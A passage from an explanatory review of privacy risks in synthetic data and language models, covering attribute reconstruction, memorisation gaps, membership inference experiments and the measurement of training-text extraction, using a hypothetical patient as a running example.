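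Always guessing the most common value scores about 10.5. CoBP-RA, a new attack and the strongest on average, starts with the random forest's guesses and uses them to correct each other. If the forest gives two diagnoses similar probabilities for Brandt but gives prednisolone a high probability, CoBP-RA checks which diagnosis goes with prednisolone in the synthetic rows most like hers.

Golob and colleagues conclude that the generator matters far more than the attack. On any one release, the three strongest attacks score within three points of each other, while the random forest's score ranges from 16.0 to 52.3 across releases. The conclusion holds only for competent attacks. Logistic regression scores about 17 on cell suppression, TabDDPM and Synthpop alike, so a data holder who tested only with it would see no difference between them. Cell suppression protects so poorly because it publishes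 the surviving rows unaltered, and an attacker can often look the person up.

What the attacker knows also matters, and in ways that are hard to foresee. Going from three known columns to six raised the random forest's score by 15.5 points, and four more columns added only 2.7. Six columns about behaviour, such as employment and working hours, were more useful than six demographic ones on Adult, but on a diabetes dataset the demographic columns were more useful. Measures of realism are no substitute for an attack either. The neural generator TVAE and MST at ε = 0.1 reproduced the individual columns about equally well, yet attacks on TVAE's tables scored roughly half again as high. (Raising epsilon increased reconstruction mainly up to about 10.)

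### Memorisation, or a good model of the population

A high score may have nothing to do with any individual's record. On Adult, the random forest scored 90.0 on the column that encodes education level as a number, because the attacker already knew each person's education level.

Golob and colleagues therefore test for memorisation with a matched comparison. They draw two separate sets of records from the same population, fit the generator to the first set only and produce one synthetic table. They then use that table to attack the people in each set, which gives a score T for the first set and H for the second. The memorisation gap is T − H. In the main test, each generator learned from 1,000 rows of Adult, and the attacker knew every attribute of a person except whether their income was high or low. Each score is the average of three attacks.

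| Release | Training records (T) | Held-out records (H) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST (ε = 1) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

For groups of 1,000 people, half with high incomes and half with low, these scores mean that the attacker against TabDDPM would be right about 864 people from the training data and 729 similar people outside it. Being in the data therefore exposes 135 more people. Against Synthpop, the figures are 737 and 721, a difference of only 16.

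Attacks on outsiders score about the same against the two generators, at 72.9 and 72.1, so testing only on outsiders would make them look equally risky. Both have learned the link between income and the other columns about equally well, and that link makes a synthetic table useful. TabDDPM has also retained details of particular people, which help an attacker only when asking about those people. Its gap between those people and outsiders is about eight times Synthpop's, but the exact ratio means little because Synthpop's gap of 1.6 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is safer to say that TabDDPM clearly memorised and that Synthpop showed no sign of it.

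The size of the gap also depends on how predictable people already are. If H were 95, the gap could not exceed 5. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues adjust for this by dividing by the room that is left:

adjusted gap = (T − H) / (100 − H)

For TabDDPM, memorisation closed about half of the gap between the score an attacker could get from population-level information alone and a perfect score (13.5 / 27.1, or about 0.50). For Synthpop, it closed about 6% of the gap (1.6 / 27.9, or about 0.06).

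*Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses a different baseline. It trains one classifier on the synthetic data and another on separate real data, then compares their success. This can miss a leak if the generator has blurred the patterns in the population, because the harm to the first classifier may cancel out whatever it gains from memorised records. Testing members and outsiders on the same release avoids the problem.

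In a stricter check, the tester removes the pattern altogether by replacing Brandt's diagnosis with one drawn at random before fitting the generator. Nothing in the population predicts a random value, so an attack that recovers it more often than chance must be drawing on her row. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues adopt this check from *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023). The attack in that paper inferred individuals' secret attributes better than knowledge of the population could explain.

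A success rate is hard to interpret without such a baseline. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) re-examined attacks on trained machine-learning models. In three of four settings, three of the published attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. The better ones did about as well as ordinary imputation, which fills in missing values from correlations and needs no access to the model.

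The memorisation gap has limits too. The table above covers one hidden column and small training sets, and TabDDPM exposed people less when trained on more rows. The gap is also an average, so it can hide a few badly exposed people, as Golob and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether inferring a general pattern is a breach

If most successful reconstruction reflects patterns in the population, as Golob and colleagues find, then the privacy risk depends largely on whether such inferences violate anyone's privacy. This question arose in a dispute over the 2020 US census. Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. They found that the predictions were as accurate with the new differentially private census data as with the old data, and concluded that the new system might not protect everyone.

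Ten experts on differential privacy and cryptography replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), comparing the predictions to the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who hears that Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk is raised, even if he never took part in a study. They argue that if this were a breach, science would be a privacy attack. They add that the prediction depends on the inputs rather than the person, since a voter who moves across the country may get a different one. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects on similar grounds to the older practice of comparing what an attacker knows before and after a release, because that measure would count every scientific finding as a violation. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification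 Attack* uses what it calls a "simple inference non-attack", which is to guess that each resident belongs to the majority group on their block.

On the other side, Golob and colleagues point out that what an attacker learns about a person can harm them whether or not they were in the data. If an insurer infers Brandt's sarcoidosis from a table of other patients and raises her premium, she is harmed even though the generator was not trained on her record. European guidance from 2014 also lists inference among three risks that an anonymised release must resist. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues report that the guidance defines inference as deducing one attribute from others through correlations in the data, which would seem to include general patterns. They think treating general inferences as personal data would stretch the law too far. That view favours the commercial interests of a company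 whose product is meant to preserve such patterns.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Leaving Brandt's record out or using a better generator would have protected her if the table leaked that record, but not if the insurer relied on a general pattern. In the second case, the hospital could only have published less, or the law could have barred insurers from using the inference. Bun and colleagues are right that no privacy technique can hide a pattern and still let researchers find it, but neither that nor a memorisation gap of zero shows that publishing the pattern is harmless.

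Small groups make it harder to distinguish a pattern in the population from a fact about particular people. In the k-anonymous hospital table described earlier, all four rows matching a 31-year-old man listed cancer. This is a fact about those four patients and does not extend to other 31-year-old men in the area, even though it looks like a general pattern.

*Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) offers a criterion that handles such cases. (This is Edith Cohen, not the Cohen who attacked the EdX data.) Earlier definitions compared an attacker's success with the best guess anyone could make without seeing the release. Suppose each picture in a collection is the Mona Lisa with probability one half and otherwise a photograph of an ordinary citizen. Guessing that the collection contains the Mona Lisa is almost always right. No attack can beat that guess, so under those definitions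 even recovering a citizen's photograph would not count as a successful attack.

Their solution is to use the attacker's own guess as the baseline. The attacker studies a release made from a dataset S and produces a guess z. One then checks z against S and also against T, a fresh dataset from the same source. The release procedure is resilient if, for every possible attacker,

Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[z matches T] + δ

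Recovering the Mona Lisa doesn't count because it matches both datasets, whereas the citizen's photograph matches only S. Similarly, "a woman in her sixties with high blood pressure" matches almost any hospital's table, but "a woman born on 14 May 1961 in postcode 4021 with sarcoidosis" matches almost no table except the one that includes Brandt.

The memorisation test approximates this criterion, but it compares different people rather than different datasets and uses only three attacks, whereas Cohen and colleagues require resilience to every attack. A large gap is therefore good evidence of a leak, but a small one does not prove that the procedure is safe. The criterion also requires fresh datasets. A hospital can hold back some patients' records, but someone attacking a finished chatbot faces one fixed model and one fixed training set. Cohen and colleagues note that there is then no clear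 distribution to draw from, which also complicates matched comparisons for text.

### Which people each attack exposes

Golob and colleagues also turned reconstruction into a membership test by running the attack on a candidate record and treating a good reconstruction as a sign that the record was in the training data. They compared this with a simple attack that scores each candidate by its distance to the nearest synthetic row. Both attacks ranked the releases in almost the same order. The de-identified tables were the most exposed, followed by TabDDPM, and attacks on MST did no better than guessing. The distance attack can work where DCR fails because it scores each candidate separately, whereas DCR measures distances from the synthetic rows and reduces them all to one number.

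The two attacks' rankings of individuals matched much less closely. Of 10,000 people in TabDDPM's training data, 3,269 were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. With two unrelated rankings, the number would be roughly 5,000. These people's relative exposure depended on the attack, but a place in the top half does not mean that an attacker would identify them.

People whom only the distance attack ranked high tended to have ordinary quasi-identifiers, rare values in the hidden columns and a near-exact copy in the synthetic table. Those whom only reconstruction ranked high more often had unusual quasi-identifiers, and were more often women or members of racial minorities. Their hidden values were common, and they had no exact copy in the table. A hospital that only searches for copies will tend to miss this second group.

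Unusual people were also more exposed to reconstruction when the generator was a diffusion model. Golob and colleagues found that, with TabDDPM, the 10% of people with the most atypical quasi-identifiers had an average reconstruction score 3.4 times that of everyone else. American Indian and Alaska Native people, who made up 1.1% of the data, scored 8.4, compared with 1.2 for White people. Few synthetic rows share a rare profile, so those that do may reveal more about the one real person behind them. With Synthpop, and with MST at ε = 1, atypical people scored about the same as everyone else, so they are not simply easier to guess. The scores give extra weight to rare hidden values, so a score 3.4 times as high does not mean 3.4 times as many correct guesses.

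Cell suppression produced a different distribution of risk. Golob and colleagues summarise it as a risk to common people instead of rare ones, but their figures are more mixed. American Indian and Alaska Native people scored only 4.1, against 29.8 for White people, because the method removes the rarest records. But Black people scored 61.0, and atypical people overall scored 2.3 times as high as the rest. Suppression seems to protect people whose records are rare enough for the software to delete, but not unusual people whose records are just common enough to stay in the table.

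## Membership inference against language models

Suppose an attacker has a copy of Ilse Brandt's discharge letter and wants to know whether it was in the huge collection of documents used to train a language model. Many language models give access to token probabilities, so the attacker can measure how well the model predicts the letter itself, which someone with only a synthetic table cannot do. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log P over the letter's tokens, where a lower loss means better prediction. But a letter full of stock phrases has a low loss under any model, so the attacker also needs to know what the loss would have been if the model had been trained without Brandt's letter.

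### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimates this with reference models, as the strongest attacks on tables do. The attacker records the letter's loss under many models trained with it and many trained without it. A bell curve fitted to each group shows which losses are typical. The attacker then computes

Λ(x) = p_IN(f_θ(x)) / p_OUT(f_θ(x))

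where x is the letter, f_θ(x) is its loss under the target model θ, and p_IN and p_OUT are the two curves.

As an invented example, say the letter's loss averages 2.90 under models trained on it and 2.95 under models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model gives 2.88, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5, which is weak evidence of membership. If one in 1,000 candidate letters was in the training data, the chance that this one was rises only to about one in 400.

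Few researchers could afford to train many reference models of this kind. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000, each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on a public collection of web text. They reduced the cost by training each model on a random half of a fixed pool of documents, which also made this a matched comparison. Every document was in about half of the models' training sets, so 128 reference models were enough for the whole pool, whereas the attack on tables needs a new set of models for each target.

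The attack worked, but not well, under ordinary training conditions, in which each model went through its data once with about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. Across seven model sizes, the AUC ranged from 0.547 for the model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for the one with 85 million, with no steady trend by size. Adding reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2% in the case tested.

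Repeating the training data made a larger difference. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset. Hayes and colleagues also trained the same architecture on half the data twice, which kept the total number of tokens the same. The AUC was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second, which suggests that the second pass mattered far more than the smaller dataset. Ten passes raised a larger model's AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. At very low false-positive rates, though, extra passes did not help, and the attack sometimes identified fewer members than before.

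These scores are higher than the averages of 0.54 to 0.59 that *Synth-MIA* reported for synthetic tables, but the attackers had different resources. Hayes and colleagues knew the target's architecture and training procedure, and they could draw reference data from the same pool as its training data. An outsider attacking a commercial model has none of this, and commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment.

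### Why cheaper attacks looked strong

Attackers who cannot train reference models use simpler scores. They may flag texts with a low loss, compare the loss with that of another existing model, or look only at the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Several papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for these attacks, which should have raised doubts because LiRA scored lower even with 128 reference models.

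Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five such attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data, the Pile, comes with a held-out portion from the same sources. When the non-members came from that portion, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code. Duan and colleagues then replaced the held-out Wikipedia articles with articles created from August 2023 onwards, while the members dated from before March 2020. This change alone raised the best attack's AUC on the largest model from 0.579 to 0.796.

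The earlier papers had often chosen their non-members this way, because a text written after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this choice reveals about which texts are members. They built "blind" classifiers that never query a model, and these beat the best published attack on all eight test sets they examined. Four of the sets are below.

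| Members and non-members | False-positive rate | Members caught by best attack | Members caught without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages from before 2017; pages from 2023 on | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Research papers from before March 2023; papers from that month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers from February 2023; papers from March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Images with English captions; images with captions translated into English | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

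The methods were crude. For the research papers in the second row, Das and colleagues guessed "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, and this produced no false positives. Even a one-month gap produced a detectable difference, since papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which came out that month.

Das and colleagues conclude that evaluations of this kind do not measure leakage from the model. That is fair, but it does not mean that the models leak nothing. Some of the blind classifiers were trained on labelled members and non-members, while many of the attacks had no such labels, so an attack that loses to them may still have picked up a real signal. The test sets cannot separate that signal from the differences between members and non-members that the blind classifiers use. Sarmin and colleagues had raised a similar objection to Stadler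 and colleagues' experiment on tables.

### Adding documents by coin flip

A cleaner test adds randomly chosen documents to the training data and changes nothing else. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* with OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the model's data and training procedure. They re-ran the official final stage of pre-training, on 50 billion tokens. For the insertions, they paired documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and added one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The reference model came from the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions.

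The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document from each pair inserted once. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner, so even a single exposure has a measurable effect. The extra gain averaged 0.0221 in log-probability per token, which for a 1,000-token document is a factor of about four billion in the probability of the whole text. But the held-out partners had themselves gained an average of 0.0243 per token, although neither model had trained on them, probably because the model had trained on similar documents. The gains also varied widely between documents, so the attack identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, despite an AUC of 0.767. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be false positives.

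If a model predicts Brandt's letter unusually well, an attacker may therefore be seeing the effect of other letters from the same hospital in the training data. Among research papers, this spillover (0.0421 per token) was larger than the effect of including the paper itself (0.0232).

The quality of the reference model made a large difference, as did the number of documents the attacker could pool:

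| What the attacker compares the target model with | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (loss alone) | 0.519 | not given |
| The published model from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| An official run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The official run with the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column shows how many pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that a set of documents was in the training data, at a 5% false-positive rate. An attacker who averages over documents cancels out small random differences between them, but not differences between kinds of text. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers that they had never inserted into the training data with posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

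Some documents were much easier to identify than average. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the attack caught 52% of StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of research papers. Papers inserted eight times were also easy to detect, at 79%, though that figure is based on only about 100 pairs. After the later training that turns the model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. These results all come from one fairly small model and from documents added near the end of its training. Hayes and colleagues found that late documents tend to be easier to detect, so text from early in a long training run may be safer.

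### Fine-tuned models

A hospital might also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on its own discharge letters. This is much closer to fitting a generator to a table, because the dataset is small and has a clear boundary, and the model from before fine-tuning is a ready-made reference.

Attacks do far better on fine-tuning data. Anyone who fine-tunes a model knows which texts it was trained on, so an attacker can produce as many labelled examples as needed. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten public models on three collections of text and compared the predictions for each token before and after. They trained a small classifier on these comparisons to recognise members, the texts used in fine-tuning. It reached an average AUC of 0.908 on models and datasets not used in its training,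 and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it caught 17.1% of members. The attacker trains the classifier once and never has to train copies of the target model.

Even the simple difference in loss before and after fine-tuning scored 0.760. A similar comparison scored 0.603 in the OLMo experiment, where the target model had been trained on 50 billion more tokens than the reference model. The models and texts differ, so this is only a rough guide to how much fine-tuning raises the score.

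The classifier also worked on three kinds of language model built quite differently from those it was trained on, with AUCs of 0.936 to 0.972. Ilić and colleagues infer that leakage is intrinsic to the standard objective of predicting the next token. This inference is too broad, because they attacked only fine-tuned models. Hayes and colleagues trained models from scratch with the same objective and found a much weaker signal. The attack also needs the original model and the full list of token scores, which many commercial services do not provide.

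### What counts as a record

Studies of tables usually assume that each row represents one person, and *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. Text has no equivalent unit, so the question "was it in the training data?" may have no clear answer.

One difficulty is that large parts of a "non-member", a document held out of training, can still appear word for word in the training data. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also occur in the training data, compared with 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for computer code. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, one attack's AUC on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. They do not recommend this as a fair test, since it selects unusual non-members, but it shows that some of the apparent failure of membership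 inference comes from how researchers distinguish members from non-members.

The line between members and non-members can also be too strict. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in training documents with a random one. At a threshold that flagged 10% of genuine non-members, the attack flagged fewer than 1% of these altered documents. This partly reflects how sensitive the scores are to improbable words, since a random token rarely fits its sentence. But with 5% of tokens replaced by words of similar meaning, the attack still flagged only 4.0% of research papers and 8.2% of Wikipedia articles. If an attacker's copy of Brandt's letter differs slightly from the one in the training data, the attack may classify it as a non-member even though the model was trained on every fact in it.

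Her diagnosis may also appear in a referral, an insurance file and an email to her sister. If the developer removes the discharge letter, the correct membership answer for that letter becomes "no", but the model can still learn the diagnosis from the other documents. An attacker could pool all of these documents. Banaei and colleagues' result for collections suggests that a dozen texts about one person might be enough to infer membership when a single text is not, much as linked tables exposed people whom single tables did not. But they did not test this on people, and the attacker would need comparable documents about someone known to be absent from the training data.

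Training a model on a person's records can even affect its predictions on other records of theirs that it was never trained on. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that including a patient's old records in a diagnostic model's training data shifted its predictions on the same patient's later records, even when the patient's health had changed in the meantime. A membership test on the later record alone would correctly class it as a non-member, but would not reveal that the patient was in the training data. Choosing what to count as one record is the same problem as choosing the privacy unit in differential privacy.

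### From weak membership inference to low risk

There is some support for concluding that a model is safe if even a strong membership inference attack barely beats guessing. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes membership inference as the primary tool for measuring leakage and says that it bounds the success of other attacks. Anyone who could extract Brandt's letter because the model had memorised it could also confirm that the letter was in the training data. So if no membership attack can succeed, this kind of extraction cannot succeed either.

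But a developer knows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. The bound also concerns the record that the test adds or removes. If the training data contains 1,000 identical copies of the letter, removing one will change the model very little, and no membership inference attack could do better than chance at telling whether that copy was there. The model might still reproduce the letter on request.

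Successful membership inference also does not mean that extraction will succeed. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data of a model with 140 million parameters, and 713 of them were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would continue with the correct next 50. For the training document that was easiest to extract, this was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between vulnerability to membership inference and vulnerability to extraction. However, this small model had gone through its data only once and almost nothing was extractable, so there was little for membership scores to correlate with. The result shows that a document can be detectable without being recoverable, but it is weaker evidence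 about larger models that have memorised passages.

Averages are a further problem. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the exposure of individual patients in seven medical datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and emergency-department records. For each dataset they trained 200 diagnostic models on random halves of the patients. They then compared the models' confidence on a record when it was in the training data with their confidence when it was not:

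AUC(x) = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the (transformed) confidence in each group of models, and Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. Each record has its own AUC, which is the chance that a model trained on the record gives it higher confidence than a model trained without it. Each patient's score is the highest among their records.

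In every dataset a small number of patients had scores near 1, although the usual average over all records was close to guessing. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* recommends reporting the average attack at a very low false-positive rate, but this did not properly reveal these patients either. On a set of skin images, no patient scored 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a large network pre-trained on other images. Each patient's score is the highest among their records, which inflates the figures a little. With 200 models, the standard error for a record that leaks nothing is about 0.04, so a patient with 20 such records would typically score about 0.58, still far below 0.95.

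The risk also varied between groups of patients. Records of patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of emergency records as in the whole dataset. Knolle and colleagues attribute such differences at least partly to some groups having few records.

It is an open question whether results for language models also hide a separate group of highly exposed people. Knolle and colleagues studied models that output a diagnosis rather than text, and they leave generative models to future work. If anything, the OLMo results suggest otherwise, since Banaei and colleagues describe a broad shift across all documents and no separate group of highly exposed ones. But they inserted each document in only one training run, so they could not measure how reliably a given document would be detectable across repeated runs.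 *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested a model trained on health records, using up to 1,024 tokens of a patient's history. It found no clear separation between members and non-members, but still called for tests at the individual level.

The same paper points out that detecting membership is not in itself a privacy risk, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) goes much further. It argues that an attack is a real threat only if its precision is close to perfect and the data meet strict conditions that are often improbable. For example, the training data would have to cover the whole relevant population, since otherwise a person can plausibly deny whatever the attacker infers. These conditions are reasonable for certainty, but a strong suspicion can also harm people. They are also easier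 to meet in some settings than the paper suggests. Knolle and colleagues mention a model that predicts how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Anyone shown to be in its training data has cancer, whether or not the dataset covers every patient.

The sceptics have a better case when Brandt's letter is part of a general collection of web text. Learning that a developer used the letter might matter in a lawsuit, but it would tell an attacker who already has the letter almost nothing new about her health. The greater danger is that someone who has never seen the letter gets the model to produce it, and a membership score does not measure that.

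## Extracting training text from language models

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and searched it for passages from the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports 604 distinct memorised passages, 32 of them with contact details such as a phone number. Some of the 604 were random-looking strings that occurred in only one training document. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that $200 worth of queries to ChatGPT yielded more than 10,000 training passages, including personal details of dozens of people.

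Counts like these depend on how long the attackers searched. Researchers instead start from known training passages to estimate what share of a model's training data it would reproduce.

### Prefix and suffix

The standard test is called discoverable extraction. The tester splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the model's continuation matches the suffix exactly. If Ilse Brandt's discharge letter was in the training data, the prefix might end with "was admitted on 3 March 2024 with" and the suffix might begin with "sarcoidosis". The suffix is usually 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. The tester normally uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so one run gives a yes-or-no result.

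Carlini and colleagues used this test in 2022 with prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and found that GPT-J, an open model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023), which recounts this finding, calls the test similar to attribute inference. In both, the attacker has part of a record and wants the rest.

Greedy decoding can miss passages that a model would often produce in ordinary use. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. The first 36 tokens of the greedy output matched the training text, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged there and never returned to the training text. Yet every later token of the true suffix was the most probable one, given the correct text before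 it. Chatbots usually sample tokens at random according to their probabilities. Sampling this way from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, Pythia would produce the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

The tester can compute that figure without generating anything. It is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, and a single pass of the model over the passage provides them all. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

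1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 16.2% chance of extracting a given text, six attempts have a 65% chance of extracting it at least once, and 17 attempts have a 95% chance. Repeated attempts are a realistic threat when the attacker can check the results, for instance by ringing a phone number. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no standard values for the number of attempts (n) or the probability of extraction (p), because a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for personal data.

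A suffix with one misplaced comma fails this test, although it would expose Brandt just as much. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a small edit distance of the true suffix. Edit distance is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text. Two slightly different versions had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the total was at least 35.8%.

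Computing the total probability of all near matches exactly is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two tokens. Sampling is slow too, since reliably estimating a one-in-1,000 probability takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues use beam search, which extends many partial continuations in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones, typically 20, at each step. The combined probability of the near matches it finds is a guaranteed minimum for the total. When near matches were counted, the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B would reproduce, on average, at least once in 1,000 attempts rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

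Edit distance is a crude guide to harm, though, because a misplaced comma in a medical letter doesn't hide the diagnosis, while one wrong digit in a telephone number makes it someone else's number.

### When a match is evidence of memorisation

Models can also reproduce text that was never in their training data, most simply when asked to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 other passages, and it repeated both equally often.

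Some published methods can count a text as memorised even if the model never saw it in training. One of them searches for a prompt that makes the model output a given text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. With Llama 2 13B, this method succeeds on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues found that it succeeds equally well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The method's success therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 memorised the Gretzky line, although it may well have.

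Very short matches are another source of false claims. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper criticises a paper which reported that fine-tuned chatbots could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That paper counted every run of five matching words across 100 outputs per excerpt, and its prompts contained plot summaries about half as long as the excerpts. It ran no controls to measure how many such matches would occur without memorisation. The criticism of the 85–90% figure is convincing, but the criticised paper also found unbroken matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

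### The conformal test

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* turns the matched comparison into a rule for judging a single passage. The rule is called a conformal test, and it works as follows:

1. The tester chooses the passages to test, the candidates, and N controls. The controls come from the same kind of source and have the same length and format, but neither they nor near-copies of them were in the training data.
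2. The tester fixes an acceptable false-positive rate, α, before looking at any scores.
3. The tester scores every control, for example by the probability that the model continues its prefix with its suffix.
4. The tester multiplies α by N + 1 and rounds down to get a whole number K. The K-th highest control score becomes the threshold.
5. The tester scores each candidate in exactly the same way and calls it memorised only if its score is above the threshold.

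An equivalent method is to compute a p-value for each candidate and call it memorised if the value is at most α:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

With 999 controls and α = 1%, K is 10, so Brandt's letter would have to score higher than the tenth-highest control. If the letter was not in the training data and is otherwise like the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. With only 50 controls, K would be 0, and the test could not classify any text as memorised at α = 1%.

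Prompts that ask the model to repeat a text raise the controls' scores as much as the candidates', so the threshold rises and nothing passes. The test therefore needs no rule against them. The model may still have memorised a letter that fails, but in a way the chosen prompt does not reveal. The false-positive rate applies to each letter separately, so false claims add up when a tester checks many.

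Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 training passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. The model continued each 50-token prefix by greedy decoding.

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from the controls | Difference |
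|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of unseen ones. A test on training passages alone would have counted the full 7.54% as extraction, although ordinary prediction could account for about 24% of it. With 50-token suffixes, that share falls to about 5%, and even this is too high because the only control passage the model reproduced turned out to be in the training data.

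At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the difference is 2.64 points for 50-token suffixes and 1.06 points for 10-token ones, so the larger difference in the first row does not make short suffixes the better test. Many 10-token suffixes are so predictable that a candidate needs a probability close to 1 to stand out from the controls.

The objection that Das and colleagues raised about membership inference also applies to choosing controls by date. If OLMo 2 predicts 2024 entries less well only because they describe newer events, the false-positive rates in the table are too low, and prediction explains more than 24% of the short matches. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they can only make a best effort at matching. The objection is weaker for 50-token suffixes, because newer subject matter is unlikely to explain why exact reproduction almost disappears.

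### The same control as for tables

The last column is calculated in the same way as Golob and colleagues' memorisation gap for tables, by subtracting what an attacker could achieve without memorisation. The result is 13.5 points for the generator TabDDPM and 5.70 points for OLMo 2 with 10-token suffixes.

The sizes of the two gaps are not comparable. Golob and colleagues' attacker had to choose between a high and a low income, so even an attacker who had learned nothing would often be right. A 50-token suffix has a vast number of alternatives, and the success rate on unseen text is close to zero. A long match can therefore be strong evidence that the model memorised a particular passage. In the income attack, the gap gives a rough estimate of how many correct guesses are due to memorisation but not which ones, so a correct guess about one person cannot be strong evidence of memorisation.

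A passage can also pass the conformal test and still be impractical for an attacker to extract. In the Wikipedia experiment, the probability threshold for 50-token suffixes fell as low as 0.0000089. An attacker would need about 340,000 attempts for a 95% chance of generating a suffix just above that threshold, and extracting some passages from books would take longer than the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that pass the test and that an attacker could almost certainly obtain within a realistic number of attempts.

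### Email addresses and telephone numbers

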